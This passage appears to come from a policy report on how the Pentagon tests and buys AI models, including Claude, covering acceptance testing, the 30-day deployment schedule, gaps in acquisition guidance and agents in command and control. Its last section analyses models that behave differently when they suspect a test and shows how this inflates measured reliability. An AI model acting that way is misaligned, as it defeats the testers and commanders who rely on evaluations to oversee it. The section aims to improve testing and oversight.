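A contract can refer to such facts, but a supplier that cannot see how its customer uses the product will rarely detect a breach. If every supplier sets its own restrictions, a commander using software from five companies may have to follow five sets of rules. A law applies to all suppliers, and the public can hold legislators responsible for it. This is the strongest point in the Pentagon's favour. But Congress is slow, and a company may be asked to sell a new capability long before any law addresses it.

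The two restrictions also call for different treatment. Testers could check Anthropic's claim that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The parties could have agreed on a task, an error rate and a test, and let the restriction lapse if Claude passed. Neither side appears to have proposed this. Better performance would not resolve the objection to mass surveillance, because a more accurate model would make surveillance more effective, and no acceptance criterion can settle whether the government should do it.

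In June 2026 the White House sided with the Pentagon on suppliers' control over AI systems. Its memorandum on national security requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Much of this is straightforward to test, unlike objectivity. Engineers can disconnect the system from the supplier's network, check that it still runs, and compare the model's files with the approved version.

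### Thirty days to deploy a new model

The 30-day schedule has a reasonable purpose. If a developer releases a model every three months and the Pentagon takes four months to test each one, it will never finish testing a model before its replacement comes out.

Testing a language model can also be much faster than testing a weapon. The 2,302 trials needed to show 99.9 percent reliability would take the drone seven months of flying, but an LLM can produce 2,302 answers in hours. If each answer takes an expert 15 minutes to check, four experts could finish in under four weeks, just within the 30-day deadline, provided they already had the questions and an agreed definition of failure. But 30 days is much too short to plan an exercise with typical users, run it and analyse the results.

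Each release also needs its own evidence. Anthropic told the California court that it cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. A new model can have a higher average score and still fail tasks that the old one did correctly. Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 test tasks right and the new one gets 930. The new model may get 70 tasks right that the old one got wrong, but fail 40 that the old one got right. Staff who rely on the old model for those 40 tasks will be worse off, and may not notice. A buyer could therefore set a second threshold for how many of these new failures it will accept.

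The Pentagon could meet its schedule without accepting every new model for every task. It could release a new model for routine office work after 30 days and keep the old one for intelligence analysis until longer tests were complete.

### Testing rules that leave out generative AI

DOT&E's Manual 5000.101 has the most detailed rules for operational testing of AI. Until testing methods mature, it excludes generative AI, including LLMs, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The manual took effect in December 2024, and a year later the Pentagon began giving generative AI to its whole workforce.

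The exclusion has a technical reason, which is that precision and recall require a correct answer for each case, but an intelligence report can have many good summaries. Experts may also disagree about whether leaving out a detail is an error. But the lack of a mature method did not delay the purchases. The ethical principles and the general rules on operational testing still apply, but programmes have less guidance on applying them to these models.

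According to the court order, the Pentagon and cloud companies tested the security of each new Claude model and ran their own evaluations before it entered operational use. They gave the model prompts resembling real work and compared its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations. This procedure is a sound basis for a test, but the order does not mention any score a model had to reach.

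The wider purchasing rules have similar gaps. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They invented two programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, and divided each into planning tasks. For each task, they checked whether official documents gave explicit, partial or no support on matters especially important for AI.

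The documents worked well for cyber security and for delivering software in stages. They gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing how a model was developed, deciding when to retrain it and dealing with declining performance. Supplementary guidance filled some of these gaps but was scattered. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that a programme office might need. They recommend creating an AI version of the pathway and changing the standard planning documents, so that staff would encounter these questions during their normal work.

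An invented programme can show what the rules contain but not what offices do, because a skilled team may write good retraining criteria without instructions and an unskilled one may ignore clear guidance. The list of 20 also omits Manual 5000.101, so the study may understate the guidance available for other kinds of AI.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to early 2025. In some cases companies had offered AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. An agency can discover a useful product this way, but it then has no requirement from which to derive an acceptance criterion and may end up using the supplier's own measures.

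Some agencies bought AI as a continuing service, in which the supplier provides outputs, not just software. A single acceptance test is poorly suited to such a purchase because the service can change afterwards. GAO also found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded lessons from their AI purchases, such as which testing terms had worked, though all four agreed to start doing so. The thirteen cases cannot represent the whole government, and all the contracts predate the January 2026 terms.

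Work on common methods has begun. The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies until early October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so someone still has to specify the requirement and the conditions. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 separately orders the Pentagon to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's guide for programme managers, notes that they face the act's binding provisions and the 30-day requirement at the same time. Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 act in late October.

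### Agents in command and control

Testing becomes harder when a language model acts as an agent, choosing and carrying out a series of steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

Richard and colleagues argue that established testing methods rely on assumptions that agents weaken. They sort these assumptions into four groups:

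- Testers can specify the situations and behaviour to sample. An agent may choose sources and tools that no tester anticipated.
- The system stays stable. An agent's memory can change its behaviour.
- Parts that work separately also work together. Two agents may each produce a valid plan, but the plans may conflict.
- People can supervise the system. An operator may not understand a long chain of actions in time to stop it.

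Richard and colleagues looked for ways to support claims about the first three groups but left supervision for later research. They acknowledge this omission, which is significant for anyone relying on the Pentagon's promise of oversight. Their review also covers only documented practices, and armed forces may have better unpublished methods.

A good score for the model does not guarantee a reliable agent. Suppose an agent performs a task in 20 steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, it succeeds in about 82 percent of attempts (0.99²⁰). To succeed in 95 percent, it would have to get each step right about 99.74 percent of the time.

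Demonstrating that step rate with 90 percent confidence takes 898 steps without an error. Demonstrating 95 percent success on whole tasks takes 45 tasks without a failure, or 900 steps. Testing whole tasks is better for almost the same amount of work because it includes cases in which an early mistake makes later ones more likely, or in which the agent notices a mistake and corrects it.

### When a model suspects a test

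Calculations based on trial results assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A minehunting vehicle breaks down equally often whether or not anyone is testing it. People may be more careful when they know they are being tested, and a language model may also behave differently when there are signs of a test, such as fictional names or an unusually convenient opportunity to break a rule.

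Recent models sometimes voice the suspicion that they are in a test, but a model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently. Some tests also give less away than others. A contrived chance to break a rule may look suspicious, whereas a test of summarising maintenance records may look just like the real work. But if suspicion does change behaviour, the test measures a mixture:

measured reliability = *s* × reliability when suspicious + (1 − *s*) × reliability when not suspicious,

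where *s* is the share of trials in which the model suspects a test. Suppose *s* is 0.96, and the model follows its rules 99.9 percent of the time when suspicious but 90 percent of the time otherwise. Its measured reliability is about 99.5 percent. If it is never suspicious in real use, its reliability there is 90 percent.

The usual test for a reliability of 0.99 requires 230 trials without a failure and is meant to limit the buyer's risk of accepting a less reliable system to 10 percent. This model would pass about 32 percent of the time, even though it breaks its rules ten times as often in use as the threshold allows. It would be unsuspicious in only about nine of the 230 trials, and nine successes support a reliability claim of only about 0.77. To get 230 trials in which the model is not suspicious, the buyer would need to run about 5,750. The buyer would also have to identify those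 230, and a model may not reveal its suspicion.

In the Anthropic case, the California court observed that the government had not explained why testing before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. One possible explanation is that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. But any developer's models could do this, so it is a reason to test all of them better, not to single out one supplier.

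More realistic tests should help. The Pentagon could test a new model on copies of real requests from its own networks, without letting the answers affect operations. After deployment, it could check a random sample of ordinary work and compare its error rate with the test's. Suppose experts find three serious errors in 1,000 test answers and 15 in 1,000 answers from normal use. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. That would be strong evidence that the test had understated the error rate, whether because the model recognised the test or because the questions were too easy.

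Random checks suit frequent errors with modest consequences, but they are a poor defence against a rare error that could kill someone, because an accident may be the first evidence of it. For an agent in command and control, the buyer can also restrict what the software can do, as the X-62A's safety trips did. If the agent can recommend a strike but is not connected to the system that orders one, testers can verify that there is no connection without predicting the agent's behaviour.
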